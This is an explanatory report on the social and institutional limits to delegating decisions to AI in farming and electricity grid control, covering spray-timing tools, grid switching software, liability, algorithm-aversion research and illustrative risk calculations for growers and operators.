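# Social and institutional limits on delegating decisions to AI in high-stakes sectors

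## Who decides, who answers and who pays

In farming, electricity transmission and other high-stakes sectors, artificial intelligence (AI) often advises while a person decides. The software forecasts a crop disease or proposes a way to relieve an overloaded power line, and a person then follows, changes or ignores the advice. People still make the decision even where the software has done well in trials. A vineyard and a grid control room show how this arrangement works.

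### A spray and a switch

Downy mildew is a grapevine disease that thrives in warm, wet weather. *Together for the Better* (Bleyer, Lösch and colleagues, 2020) reports that it can cause new infections every five to seven days and that an untreated vineyard can lose its whole crop. Fungicides are mostly preventive, so growers have to spray before symptoms appear. VitiMeteo, a free and publicly funded forecasting service, helps them decide when to spray. It uses weather-station readings and forecasts to calculate when the next infection is likely and how much new leaf the vines have grown. One spray protects a shoot until it has grown roughly 300 to 400 square centimetres of new leaf. After that, the grower needs to spray again only if the model predicts an infection.

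This kind of spray-timing software has a good record. *Reducing the use of pesticides by 50%* summarizes its authors' pooled analysis of 80 experiments, which found the software at least as effective as spraying by the calendar. When the software halved the number of sprays, disease incidence rose by no more than 5.1%.

*Smart agriculture using digital holography and artificial intelligence* (Basso, Leoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer device, tested in a Bordeaux vineyard, that images airborne particles and uses neural networks to identify mildew spores. From June to mid-August 2022, the monitored plot received four treatments while the estate's other Merlot vines received six, and the harvests were comparable. However, that summer was fairly dry, and the comparison was not a controlled experiment. Staff also had to correct 15 to 25% of the detections they reviewed over two seasons.

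Neither tool operates the sprayer. Bleyer and colleagues write that VitiMeteo's users "must decide for themselves" whether and how much to treat. The users receive continual training in using the platform.

In the grid case, a transmission system operator runs a high-voltage grid in real time and answers for its security. Its control-room staff watch for congestion, which occurs when a power line carries, or is about to carry, more than its safe limit. They relieve it with remedial actions such as redispatch, which means paying some power plants to produce less and others to produce more. Germany's congestion costs came to about €2.77 billion in 2024, according to *Identification of Technical Design Constraints and Considerations for Transmission Grid Expansion Planning* (2025). A cheaper remedy is to switch lines or reconnect equipment inside a substation so that current takes another route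 through the existing network.

Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026), in *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, call real-time optimisation impractical for system operators because the number of possible switching configurations grows so fast. Several groups have therefore turned to AI. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) adapts a method first known for playing board games. When the grid enters an unsafe state, the program searches through possible switching actions and checks whether the grid would remain stable if it then lost one more component. It shows the operator a set of workable actions with their probable results, and the operator makes the final decision. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that work with GridOptions, a tool from the operator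 TenneT, showed that even simple switching could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%.

### Four arrangements

The grower and the grid operator have kept their decision rights. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given choice, whoever supplies the information for it. Delegation means letting a system's choice take effect without a person approving it case by case. Someone can delegate and still hold the decision right. For example, a farmer who lets a controller water the field overnight has delegated that night's irrigation, but can change the settings in the morning and is still the person a neighbour or a water authority will call.

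Engineers have classified systems by their level of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment to a recent five-level scale for AI agents. At one end of the newer scale, the user directs every action; at the other, the user can only monitor. Four arrangements are enough for farms and grids.

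| Arrangement | What the person does | On the farm | On the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system informs | Works out what to do and does it | Forecast of mildew infection | Alarm that a line is near its limit |
| The system recommends | Approves an action before it happens | Advice to spray before the next rain | Set of proposed switching actions |
| The system acts unless vetoed | Watches and can take over | Automatic steering | Automatic generation control |
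| The system acts alone | Sets limits beforehand and checks afterwards | Milking robot | Protective relay |

Informing and recommending are hard to separate. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with elements of both, in which software gives evidence for and against several options instead of one proposal to accept or reject. The distinction between recommending an action and taking one that a person may veto matters more, because delegation starts with the second. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) makes the same distinction between a gatekeeper, whose approval forms part of the decision, and a supervisor, who can interrupt the system.

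Proposals for critical infrastructure allow full automation of some tasks and require human approval for others. Stabilising the grid within milliseconds can be fully automatic, since people are too slow to do it. Restoring service and reconfiguring the network should wait for approval, since an error may do major harm. These tasks all belong to the same industry, so delegation has to be considered separately for each decision rather than for a whole sector.

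### On the farm, one person holds most of the chain

A farmer usually makes the choice, answers for it and bears most of the loss. Duan and Fleming-Muñoz (2026), in *AI isn’t likely to wipe out all farming jobs*, make this central to their account of Australian agriculture. If an irrigation system waters at the wrong time, the farmer bears the lost yield or damaged soil, and an undetected disease may cost a season's income. AI systems "do not absorb financial loss, regulatory scrutiny or reputational damage", they write; farmers and their advisers do. They also report, from their research on how easily farmers can adopt new technologies, that farmers judge a tool by its effect on business risk, autonomy and accountability as well as by its technical performance. The essay gives examples of these risks but does not measure them or establish how far they explain what farmers do.

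The other parties bear less of the risk than the grower. An adviser who recommends the wrong treatment may lose a client or face a negligence claim, but does not lose the harvest. A winery that buys grapes under contract can often reduce the price of diseased fruit or reject the load, which leaves the grower with the loss. Software suppliers commonly disclaim liability for what a user does with a forecast.

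An insurer can cover part of the loss, subject to conditions. Crop policies often exclude damage caused by poor farming practice, so a grower who skipped a spray on a program's advice might have to show that skipping it was good practice. A trial in insured vineyards has examined whether such cover changes growers' behaviour.

### On the grid, the chain is divided

In an electric grid control room, the operator on shift makes the decisions. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) describes how operators in the United States monitor power plants, lines, voltage and frequency, and respond when a value passes its limit. The most serious breaches require immediate action. Operators have five minutes to deal with a severe frequency deviation and thirty minutes for breaches of some voltage limits. A large disturbance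 can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, which operators must sort through while they respond.

The operator's company answers to a regulator, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose reliability standards bind US grid companies. A serious violation can bring a fine of more than a million dollars a day. A company must train its staff for every task that affects reliability and must assess the state of the grid at least once every 30 minutes. A new tool comes under NERC's requirements once staff use its output in those assessments. If the tool then stops working for longer than 30 minutes, the company may have to report itself.

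European law also places duties on whoever builds or runs such a tool. The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in electricity supply. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the Act requires such systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, but does not prohibit fully automated operation. The law alone therefore does not keep AI in an advisory role.

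Losses fall mainly on people who had no part in the decision. The network owner pays for a damaged transformer. Households and businesses bear the cost of an outage, and many US utilities' terms of service limit what a customer can recover unless the company was grossly negligent. Customers also pay when an operator orders redispatch instead of accepting a proposed switch, because grid companies generally recover the cost through network charges, which adds a little to everybody's bill. But if the operator accepts a switch that causes a blackout, he or she will have to explain it to investigators.

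A grower pays personally for an unnecessary spray and for a lost crop, while a grid operator pays personally for neither redispatch nor an outage. Both still keep the AI as an adviser, so who pays cannot explain that choice on its own.

### Machines that already act without approval

Farmers and grid companies have nonetheless let machines act by themselves for many years. Automatic steering uses satellite positioning to keep a tractor, sprayer or harvester on course. In the United States, 52% of midsize farms and 70% of large crop farms used it in 2023, up from single digits in the early 2000s, according to *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*, from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. The service's earlier crop-by-crop surveys, run between 2016 and 2019, found automatic steering and guidance in use on more than half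 of the area under corn, winter wheat, soybeans and cotton.

Milking robots have spread further in some countries. A cow walks into the stall, and the machine identifies her, checks whether she is due for milking, cleans the udder and attaches the cups, often with nobody in the barn. In Norway, robots milked 67.8% of cows and supplied 69% of the delivered milk in 2025, according to *Statistikksamling fra Ku- og Geitekontrollen 2025* (Mikalsen, Smistad and Roalkvam), a statistical yearbook from the dairy cooperative TINE. In Denmark, 707 of 1,762 recorded herds, or about 40%, had robots in July 2026, according to SEGES's *Mælkekvalitet og antal AMS i Danmark* (2026). Those herds had about 34% of the cows.

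American dairies have been slower to adopt robotic milking. In 2021, uptake was highest on farms with 150 to 499 head, at only 13%. The USDA Economic Research Service attributes the gap to money. The smallest farms rely on unpaid family labour, so a robot saves them little cash, and the largest would have to rebuild their milking parlours to save labour that is already cheap per unit of milk. This explanation does not involve reluctance to let a machine decide.

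Automatic generation control balances supply and demand on the grid. It compares the actual exchange of power with neighbouring areas against the schedule, corrects for any deviation in frequency, and sends power plants new output targets every few seconds. A protective relay measures current and voltage on a piece of equipment and, if the readings indicate a fault, trips a circuit breaker, usually within a fraction of a second.

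US grid companies also use remedial action schemes, which detect conditions engineers specified in advance and then disconnect generators, cut load or reconfigure the network. Such a scheme may open the same line that an AI tool would propose to open. The scheme acts without approval because engineers have already studied the condition and the response, whereas the AI tool selects a response to whatever condition has just arisen.

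### What the automated decisions share

Three features recur in these examples: a fixed rule, errors that people see quickly, and a party known to be liable. None is decisive alone.

Whether a decision follows a fixed rule does not fully explain whether people delegate it. An engineer can write down when a relay should trip, and a farmer can check the path that a tractor should follow. But VitiMeteo's spraying strategy is also close to a written rule, and it remains advice. See & Spray, a John Deere sprayer, uses cameras and a trained AI model to recognise weeds and treats them as it drives. Farmers accept it even though nobody approves the treatment of each plant. *Automation or Augmentation*, by Hankins, Kim and Villacis, cites a 58% reduction in herbicide use compared with spraying the whole field.

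Quick discovery of errors explains more, provided that someone can still correct them. A weed that the sprayer missed is visible and can be treated on another pass. A milking fault soon shows up in the tank milk, where SEGES tracks cell counts and bacteria for conventional herds and for herds milked by different makes of robot. Mildew gives less warning. Basso and colleagues note that the fungicide must already be on the plant during an infectious phase of 12 to 24 hours, and that treatment loses much of its effect once the pathogen has entered the tissue. A switching error on the grid may be obvious at once but leave no time to correct it. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe a European case in which opening one connection split a substation in two. The power flow moved to other lines and overloaded them, and within 20 seconds the grid had separated into two islands.

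A known liable party may be necessary for delegation, but it is evidently not enough. Liability is clear in the automated cases. The farmer is responsible for the milk that leaves the farm, and the relay's owner must investigate a wrong trip and correct its cause. But the grower is just as clearly responsible for the vineyard, where decisions have not been delegated.

The size of a single error fits the farm examples better than any of these features do, since missing one weed or milking one cow badly does little harm. It fits the grid less well, because a relay that trips wrongly can help to spread a disturbance. Companies accept that risk because a fault would destroy equipment before a person could react.

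Nor does the capability of the software settle the matter. By late 2026 the leading general-purpose AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, with limited human direction. A relay or a steering controller can do nothing of the kind, and yet it acts without approval while far more capable software waits for somebody to accept its advice. Five explanations have been put forward for this, and more than one of them may be right:

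- People distrust algorithms more than the algorithms' record warrants, a tendency that psychologists call algorithm aversion.
- Refusing the advice is a sound response when each success gains little and a rare failure costs a great deal.
- Nobody except the person who relied on the system is in a position to carry the loss if it fails.
- Good results in ordinary conditions do not prove that a system will perform in the rare conditions where failure matters most.
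- Some decisions belong with people who can answer for them, however well a machine performs.

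## The view that people distrust AI more than its record warrants

One explanation for keeping AI in an advisory role is algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better. If growers and grid operators have this aversion, their caution is a mistake that costs them money.

Psychologists have compared statistical formulas with expert judgement since the 1950s, on tasks such as diagnosing patients and predicting parole violations. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a pooled analysis of 136 studies in which formulas outperformed people by 10% on average. A grower who ignores good spray-timing software may likewise be paying for treatments the crop does not need.

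### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies to find out when people reject the better forecaster. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read past students' application details and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned after each how the student had actually done. Another saw the model's forecasts alongside the actual results. A third did both, so its members could compare their own errors with the model's. The control group had no practice. All participants then made ten forecasts for money. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which paid a dollar for each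 forecast within five percentiles of the actual result.

The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, so participants who bet on their own forecasts could expect to earn less. Yet those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. This was also true when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain the result. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. The stakes were small, at most $10 in the laboratory and $1 online.

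These experiments do not show a general dislike of algorithms, though later writers have often cited them as proof of one. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that people in the control groups, who had not seen the model perform, chose it more often than they chose a human. For a grower, though, the effect of seeing errors may matter more than first impressions, because anyone who follows a disease forecast for several seasons will probably see some.

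### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference in their own experiments. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the correct answer. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced it and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. They then measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

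weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

The average score was 0.45 when advice was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when the same advice was labelled as people's. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then 152 would score 0.45. Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm when they forecast the popularity of songs and predicted romantic attraction. Researchers in the field who were asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected aversion to the algorithm.

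The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, and it also weakened with expertise. National security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Both conditions apply to growers and grid operators, who are experienced and usually have to choose between the software's advice and their own judgement.

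Two large reviews have tried to reconcile the conflicting results. Both report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) where it seemed more capable than a human and the task did not seem to need a personal approach. Where either condition was not met, they preferred the human, and more strongly (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan, coders rather than participants rated each study's setting on these two points.

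Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, reviewed two decades of experiments on consumers. They found a mild average aversion to AI (d = −0.21), which was weaker in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent years. People responded more negatively to AI in transport and public safety than in business. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that people appreciated robots more than intangible algorithms, but Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative responses.

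The two conditions in *AI aversion or appreciation?* fit what farmers have accepted so far. A satellite-guided tractor keeps a straighter line than most drivers, and the task needs no personal approach. Fungicide advice is different because growers often regard their own soil, slope and local weather as special. Zehnle and colleagues found more resistance to AI in matters of public safety, which include grid switching, but their evidence concerns consumers and may not apply to trained operators.

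A preference for humans can also have two different sources. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates them in a simple model. A person judging a piece of work approves it if

expected quality, given the evidence and the source ≥ *c*

where *c* is the person's distaste for work from that source. The person may favour humans because they believe humans are more able on average, or because *c* is higher for algorithms. Better information should correct a mistaken belief, but distaste would persist even if both sources performed equally well. Antoniou tested the model by asking people to judge answers to economic questions, labelled as the work of human economists or of AI chatbots. The participants did not systematically favour the human answers, so the experiment found no sign of either source of aversion.

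### What German wheat farmers would pay for advice

*Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a representative sample of 250 German arable farmers in autumn 2024 about advice on spraying wheat with fungicide. A decision support tool is software that forecasts or recommends but leaves the choice to a person. Fungi reduce wheat growers' yields by 15 to 20% each year, and fungicides made up 24% of German pesticide sales by weight in 2022, so both too little and too much spraying are harmful.

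Each farmer made three comparisons between advice from a human adviser and advice from an AI tool, using a slider to show what they would pay. Farmers were told that the two needed the same data and took the same time, and differed only in who analysed the data and made the recommendation. Each came with a past success rate of 85, 90 or 95%, and these rates varied across the comparisons. Success meant that farmers who followed the advice exactly had done better economically than under their previous management.

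Farmers clearly preferred the human adviser. *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that most farmers valued the AI as much as the adviser only if it performed 11 to 30% better. When the two performed equally well, farmers preferred the AI only if it cost 21 to 56% less.

A farmer might reject an AI tool simply because they expect it to give poor advice, which would not be aversion. Massfeller and colleagues therefore measured expected performance and unease about AI separately. For the unease, farmers rated 16 statements from an established scale of AI anxiety. In the payment experiment, the researchers set the performance of both sources themselves by stating the success rates. In simplified form, their analysis of that experiment is:

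difference in willingness to pay = *a* + *b* × difference in performance + *β* × AI anxiety

Both differences are the AI's figure minus the adviser's. The coefficient *b* measures how much more farmers pay for better advice, which is a sensible response to performance. *β* measures how anxiety changes the price when performance stays the same. If *β* is negative, anxious farmers offer less for the AI than neutral farmers do at every level of performance.

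The estimate of *β* was −0.35, with a 90% probability that it lay between −0.40 and −0.31. The researchers also analysed farmers' stated intention to use an AI tool, using the performance farmers expected instead of the stated success rates. In that analysis, the effect of anxiety was −0.56, with a much wider range, from −1.03 to 0.00. Intention to use the tool and willingness to pay for it were low even among farmers who were not anxious about AI, so anxiety explains only part of the reluctance.

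### How much of this is bias?

The farmers' choices were hypothetical, so nobody paid for advice or left a field unsprayed, which Massfeller and colleagues name as a limitation. It is hard to say which way this distorts the result. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that people appreciate AI more in their stated attitudes than in their behaviour, which suggests that a survey could understate aversion. Zehnle and colleagues found that effects shrink in realistic studies, which suggests that it could overstate aversion.

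Most of the 11 to 30% range must come from extending the fitted relationship beyond the choices farmers were offered. The widest gap any farmer could have seen was between success rates of 85% and 95%, a difference of ten percentage points, or about 12% in relative terms. An AI could not outperform an adviser with an 85% success rate by 30%, because it would need a success rate above 100%. For farmers at that end of the range, the result is better read as a sign that no achievable success rate would have been enough.

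A more serious problem is that a success rate measures how often advice works, but not how much is lost when it fails. Suppose two tools each improve the result in nine fields out of ten, but when they fail, one wastes a single spray and the other loses half the crop. A sensible farmer would not value them equally. Farmers who were thinking about a ruined crop may have had good reason to be cautious about a tool with a 90% success rate.

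But the survey did not state the size of the loss for the human adviser either, so prudence can explain the gap between the two only if farmers expected the AI's failures to be worse than the adviser's. They may have expected this. Massfeller and colleagues suggest that farmers fear a tool will overlook the conditions on their land or the long-term risks to their crops. An adviser who knows the farm might also notice when a recommendation makes no sense there, although the survey did not describe the adviser and the AI as differing in this way.

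The farmers' own experience gave them another reason to doubt the AI. Most had had rather bad experiences with earlier decision support tools that did not use AI, while the majority rated the past five years with their human adviser as good to excellent. They may not have believed the AI's stated success rate. In Antoniou's terms, this would be a belief about ability rather than a distaste for algorithms. The belief had some evidence behind it, though it could still be wrong about a new and better tool.

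Some laboratory evidence makes prudence less convincing as a general explanation. According to Antoniou's summary, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found that the larger an error already is, the less people care about a further increase. People may therefore reject an algorithm in favour of a less accurate human forecaster, accepting more risk of a large error for the chance of a nearly perfect answer.

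The farm survey cannot separate these possibilities because it did not vary the size of the loss. *The potential of AI decision support to improve farmers’ risk assessment* (Massfeller, 2025) outlines a follow-up experiment with Hugo Storm that could. It would vary what farmers are told about a recommendation, including its uncertainty, the relative cost of different errors and whether insurance covers a loss. Outside farming, *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (2024) examines how loss aversion interacts with algorithm aversion.

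Distrust of the advice may not be the main obstacle. Science Societies describes a survey of 312 farmers in which the largest group (70%) worried mostly about data security, cost and their own lack of knowledge, and was only somewhat concerned about whether the recommendations could be trusted. Turning down a tool because it costs too much or shares field data is not algorithm aversion. Data protection also matters to North American crop advisers, according to the University of Vermont's *farm advisors trust their gut over algorithms now*.

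### Trust in control rooms

Evidence from the grid is much thinner. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (2026). The operators saw automation as essential because more variable power generation requires more active balancing. They also worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Their hesitation came partly from past experience with too many tools and with outdated systems.

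A sample of 15 can reveal concerns that designers had missed and suggest where they come from, but it can't show how common they are. If eight of 15 randomly chosen operators shared a worry, the true share among all operators could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. If none mentioned a problem, nearly a fifth of all operators might still have it. These calculations assume random selection, but a small questionnaire may attract people with strong views.

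The survey also did not test whether operators would prefer a colleague's advice to equally good advice from a machine, so it does not measure algorithm aversion. It suggests that operators who hesitate may do so because they have used poor software, and it gives no sign that they reject automation in general.

Whether such hesitation is a mistake depends on how reliable the new tool is. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its demonstrated reliability warrants. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of economic experiments, uses this standard to identify two errors. People can reject a useful system despite credible evidence that it works, or follow a poor one despite evidence that it does not. Usage figures alone are not enough to tell which error people are making. Control-room operators who follow every recommendation, for example, may be trusting the software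 too much. Irlenbusch adds that some resistance is a matter of principle and should not count as irrational.

Air traffic control provides an example of calibrated trust among professionals. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and talked with 12 controllers and with instructors. The controllers' software warns them when aircraft may come too close. One controller recalled that at least half of the potential conflicts the software showed for a climbing aircraft "were never conflicts". Another judged it right about 90% of the time and had learned where to be careful.

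The controllers trusted the software in some situations and checked it closely in others, and they passed on what they had learned to colleagues. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an imperfect tool can be useful if its users know its weaknesses.

This kind of learning needs frequent feedback. Controllers can compare many warnings with what the aircraft then do. A vineyard has a limited number of infection periods each season, and a grower who sprays on every warning never finds out which warnings were false. Grid operators see the effect of a switching action within moments, but major failures are too rare for them to learn from experience how a tool behaves during one.

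### What makes people more willing to use an algorithm

Showing people an algorithm's results can make them more or less willing to rely on it. In the 2015 experiments, people who watched the model make individual forecasts became less willing to use it, because they saw its errors. A summary of an algorithm's performance can have the opposite effect. Antoniou cites a 2024 experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf in which such information made participants more willing to rely on an algorithm, although they still used it too little. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided between preferring a human and preferring an algorithm across a range of settings. Many shifted towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many did not.

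In farming, demonstrating a tool may not be enough to make people more willing to use it. The BEATLES project (2025), an EU project on encouraging climate-smart farming, demonstrated a web tool to participants and found no significant effect on their attitude to it or intention to use it. Most of them already recognised the value of such a tool, which may have left little room for improvement.

Neighbours may be more persuasive. *Farmers' Behavior and Policy Design in the Era of Smart Farming Technology* (Maßfeller, 2026), a dissertation by the lead researcher of the German survey, includes a study of 313 sugar beet farmers. Farmers were most likely to adopt a new technology if they could see it used in many nearby fields and also talked to many adopters. Maßfeller suggests that such social learning could reduce algorithm aversion, but the study concerned technology adoption in general and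 did not test whether farmers came to trust AI advice more.

Letting people amend the output has firmer support. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a new task and also examined whether showing people how the algorithm works helps.

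The 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather and the time. They could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. All learned that the model's predictions were off by 80 bicycles on average. One group had to use the model's predictions unchanged or do without them. Another group could also choose whether to use the model, but those who used it could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. The rest saw the predictions and could change them as they liked. About half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used each piece of information.

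| Condition | Share choosing the model | Average error, in bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 51.1% | 128.3 |
| Changes of up to 50 allowed | 73.9% | 109.5 |
| Any change allowed | No choice required | 100.0 |
| Model's workings hidden | 60.2% | 115.9 |
| Model's workings shown | 63.9% | 108.8 |

Letting participants make limited changes raised use of the model by almost 23 percentage points. Showing them how the model worked raised use by less than four points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect such a small effect on accuracy, so the charts may have helped a little. Participants saw the charts only once, before they began, and may not have studied them. Interactive explanations might work better, but the experiment did not test any.

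In this experiment, aversion to the model made predictions less accurate. People who could not change the model's predictions made the largest errors on average, because nearly half of them refused to use the model and did worse on their own. But even those who could change the predictions freely had an average error of 100 bicycles, compared with about 80 for the model alone. Most people's changes made the results worse, though 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions.

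The remedy with the best evidence therefore makes people more willing to take advice but not to delegate. The group that could not change the model's predictions came closest to delegating, because the predictions took effect without case-by-case approval. About half of that group accepted the arrangement, and they risked at most a £5 bonus.

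## The view that refusal is a sound answer to unequal risks

A grower who follows spray-timing software saves a little money with each skipped spray, but can lose most of a harvest by skipping one that was needed. Because of this asymmetric downside, the grower can believe everything the developer says about the tool's accuracy and still be right to turn it down.

### A grower's sum

Take an invented example. A grower has wealth of €10,000 per hectare and normally sprays by the calendar. In 96% of seasons, following the tool saves €250 per hectare. In the other 4%, the tool misses an infection and the grower loses €4,800. Assume for now that calendar spraying never fails. The expected gain from the tool is:

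0.96 × €250 − 0.04 × €4,800 = €48

A company with hundreds of vineyards in different regions should accept, because its gains and losses would average out. A grower with one vineyard may not survive long enough for that. Losing €4,800 takes almost half of what this grower has, and money matters more to people when they have less of it. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which treats equal percentage changes in wealth as equally important, so that halving someone's wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps. The sum then becomes:

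0.96 × ln(10,250 ÷ 10,000) + 0.04 × ln(5,200 ÷ 10,000) ≈ −0.0025

The result is negative, so the grower does better without the tool. Following it is as bad as a certain loss of about €24 per hectare.

The same figures give the highest failure rate that each kind of grower should accept. A risk-neutral grower, who cares only about the average result, can accept a failure in about 1 season in 20. For a risk-averse grower with logarithmic utility, the limit is about 1 in 27. The tool fails in 1 season in 25, so two growers could agree on every fact about it and still make different choices.

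The tool's value also depends on the grower's wealth. It is worth about €19 to a neighbour with €20,000 per hectare and the same logarithmic utility. Insurance that paid out after a failure could also make the tool's value positive for the first grower, depending on the premium.

### Spraying as self-protection

Economists call spending that makes a loss less likely self-protection. In the example, calendar spraying costs €250 more than a good season with the tool, and it removes a 4% chance of ending up €5,050 worse off, which is worth €202 on average. The grower pays €48 more than that average, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

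In pooled experiments on spray-timing software, halving the sprays led to little extra disease, which suggests that many routine sprays add little protection in an ordinary season. But an average across experiments does not show how often a single vineyard would lose most of its crop, which a cautious grower needs to know. The extra sprays could therefore be sensible self-protection or waste.

*Feeling at risk matters* (2005), a survey of managers of community water systems in South Carolina and Pennsylvania's Susquehanna basin, offers a more direct test of whether doubts about accuracy explain refusal. Managers who considered weather and climate forecasts reliable were no more likely to use them than managers who considered them unreliable, so distrust of the forecasts can't explain why some managers didn't use them.

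The payoff might explain why water managers decline to use seasonal forecasts. In *The value of seasonal climate forecasts*, Watkins and Wei (2008) used a simple economic model to work out when a seasonal forecast improves on operating rules based on the average climate. They found that the forecast may need a surprisingly high level of skill to do so, and that the usual measures of accuracy may be the wrong ones for water management. Habit is another possible explanation. *Are forecasts still for wimps?* refers to earlier interviews in which water managers said that forecasts were too unreliable and hard to fit into their existing routines.

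### Does the prospect of a loss put people off AI?

If people refuse AI because they fear losses, drawing attention to a possible loss should make them more reluctant. Two sets of experiments have tested this, with opposite results.

In *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, Bockstedt and Buckman (2025) let participants delegate a task to a human or an AI assistant. Some participants earned money for good performance, while others started with a sum of money and lost part of it for poor performance. Those who stood to gain strongly preferred the human, even after seeing the AI do better, whereas those who stood to lose chose the two at similar rates. The pattern held for simpler and harder tasks and for different amounts of money. Bockstedt and Buckman attribute it to situational awareness, arguing that people who might lose money paid closer attention to the situation.

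*Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* found the reverse among 200 German students. The students first completed 50 rounds of a tedious coding task so that they would feel they had earned their pay. Half then received €5 in cash and could lose €3 of it on an investment. The other half received €2 and could win €3 more. Each student chose whether an algorithm or a human expert would make the investment decision. The algorithm had a 70% chance of the better outcome and the expert 60%, so the possible final payments and their odds were identical in both groups.

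Most students chose the algorithm even when they could lose money, but only 77% did so, compared with 91% when they could gain money. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The researchers suggest that losing money already in hand felt more serious, and they cite earlier experiments in which algorithm aversion grew with the gravity of the decision.

Neither result shows whether growers are right to refuse. In the German experiment, the algorithm was the better choice in both groups, so the students who rejected it made a mistake. The possible loss was also small (€3), common and the same size whoever decided, whereas a missed mildew infection is rare and ruinous.

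Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, is also a weaker justification for refusal than limited wealth. A review of 607 estimates, cited in the same paper, found that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains on average. A grower who did so but was otherwise risk-neutral would accept a failure in no more than about 1 season in 39. But if the grower also regarded the €250 spraying bill as a loss, both sides of the calculation would double and the limit would return to 1 in 20. The limit therefore depends on what the grower takes as the starting point. The logarithmic calculation avoids this problem because it uses only the grower's final wealth.

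### A grid operator's sum

On the grid, the gap between gain and loss is much wider. Suppose that an AI tool proposes a switching action that would save €50,000 of redispatch, and that a blackout would cost €1 billion. Both figures are again invented. The action pays only if the chance of a blackout that it adds is below:

€50,000 ÷ €1,000,000,000 = 1 in 20,000

A tool whose proposals were safe 99.99% of the time would fail this test. It would cause a blackout once in 10,000 actions, and those blackouts would cost an average of €100,000 for every €50,000 the tool saved. Distinguishing such a tool from an acceptable one would require very long trials in ordinary conditions.

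This calculation includes no risk aversion. A blackout is a tail event, a rare outcome with very large losses, but millions of customers share the cost, and most customers' share is small compared with their wealth. Society could therefore reasonably judge switching actions by their average result. An operator who took ten such actions a day, each carrying exactly the break-even risk, would save about €180 million a year and cause a blackout roughly every five and a half years. The savings would cover the damage, but few operators with that record would keep their jobs.

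### Who gets the credit and who gets the blame

A control-room operator's incentives differ from society's. Customers share the €50,000 saving and hardly notice it, but the operator has to answer for a blackout. If each euro saved brings the operator a tenth as much credit as each euro of damage brings blame, the risk acceptable to the operator falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000. If savings bring no credit, no tool that adds risk is acceptable to the operator. A crop adviser is in a similar position, since a client will remember a ruined crop but may never discover that a spray was unnecessary.

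Regulation can add to this caution. Customers pay for redispatch, so a grid company that reduces it may have to pass the whole saving on to them, but the company still faces penalties and damage to its reputation if the switch goes wrong. Some regulators also let companies earn a return on money they invest in equipment but not on day-to-day spending. A new power line can then be more profitable than software that gets more use out of an old one.

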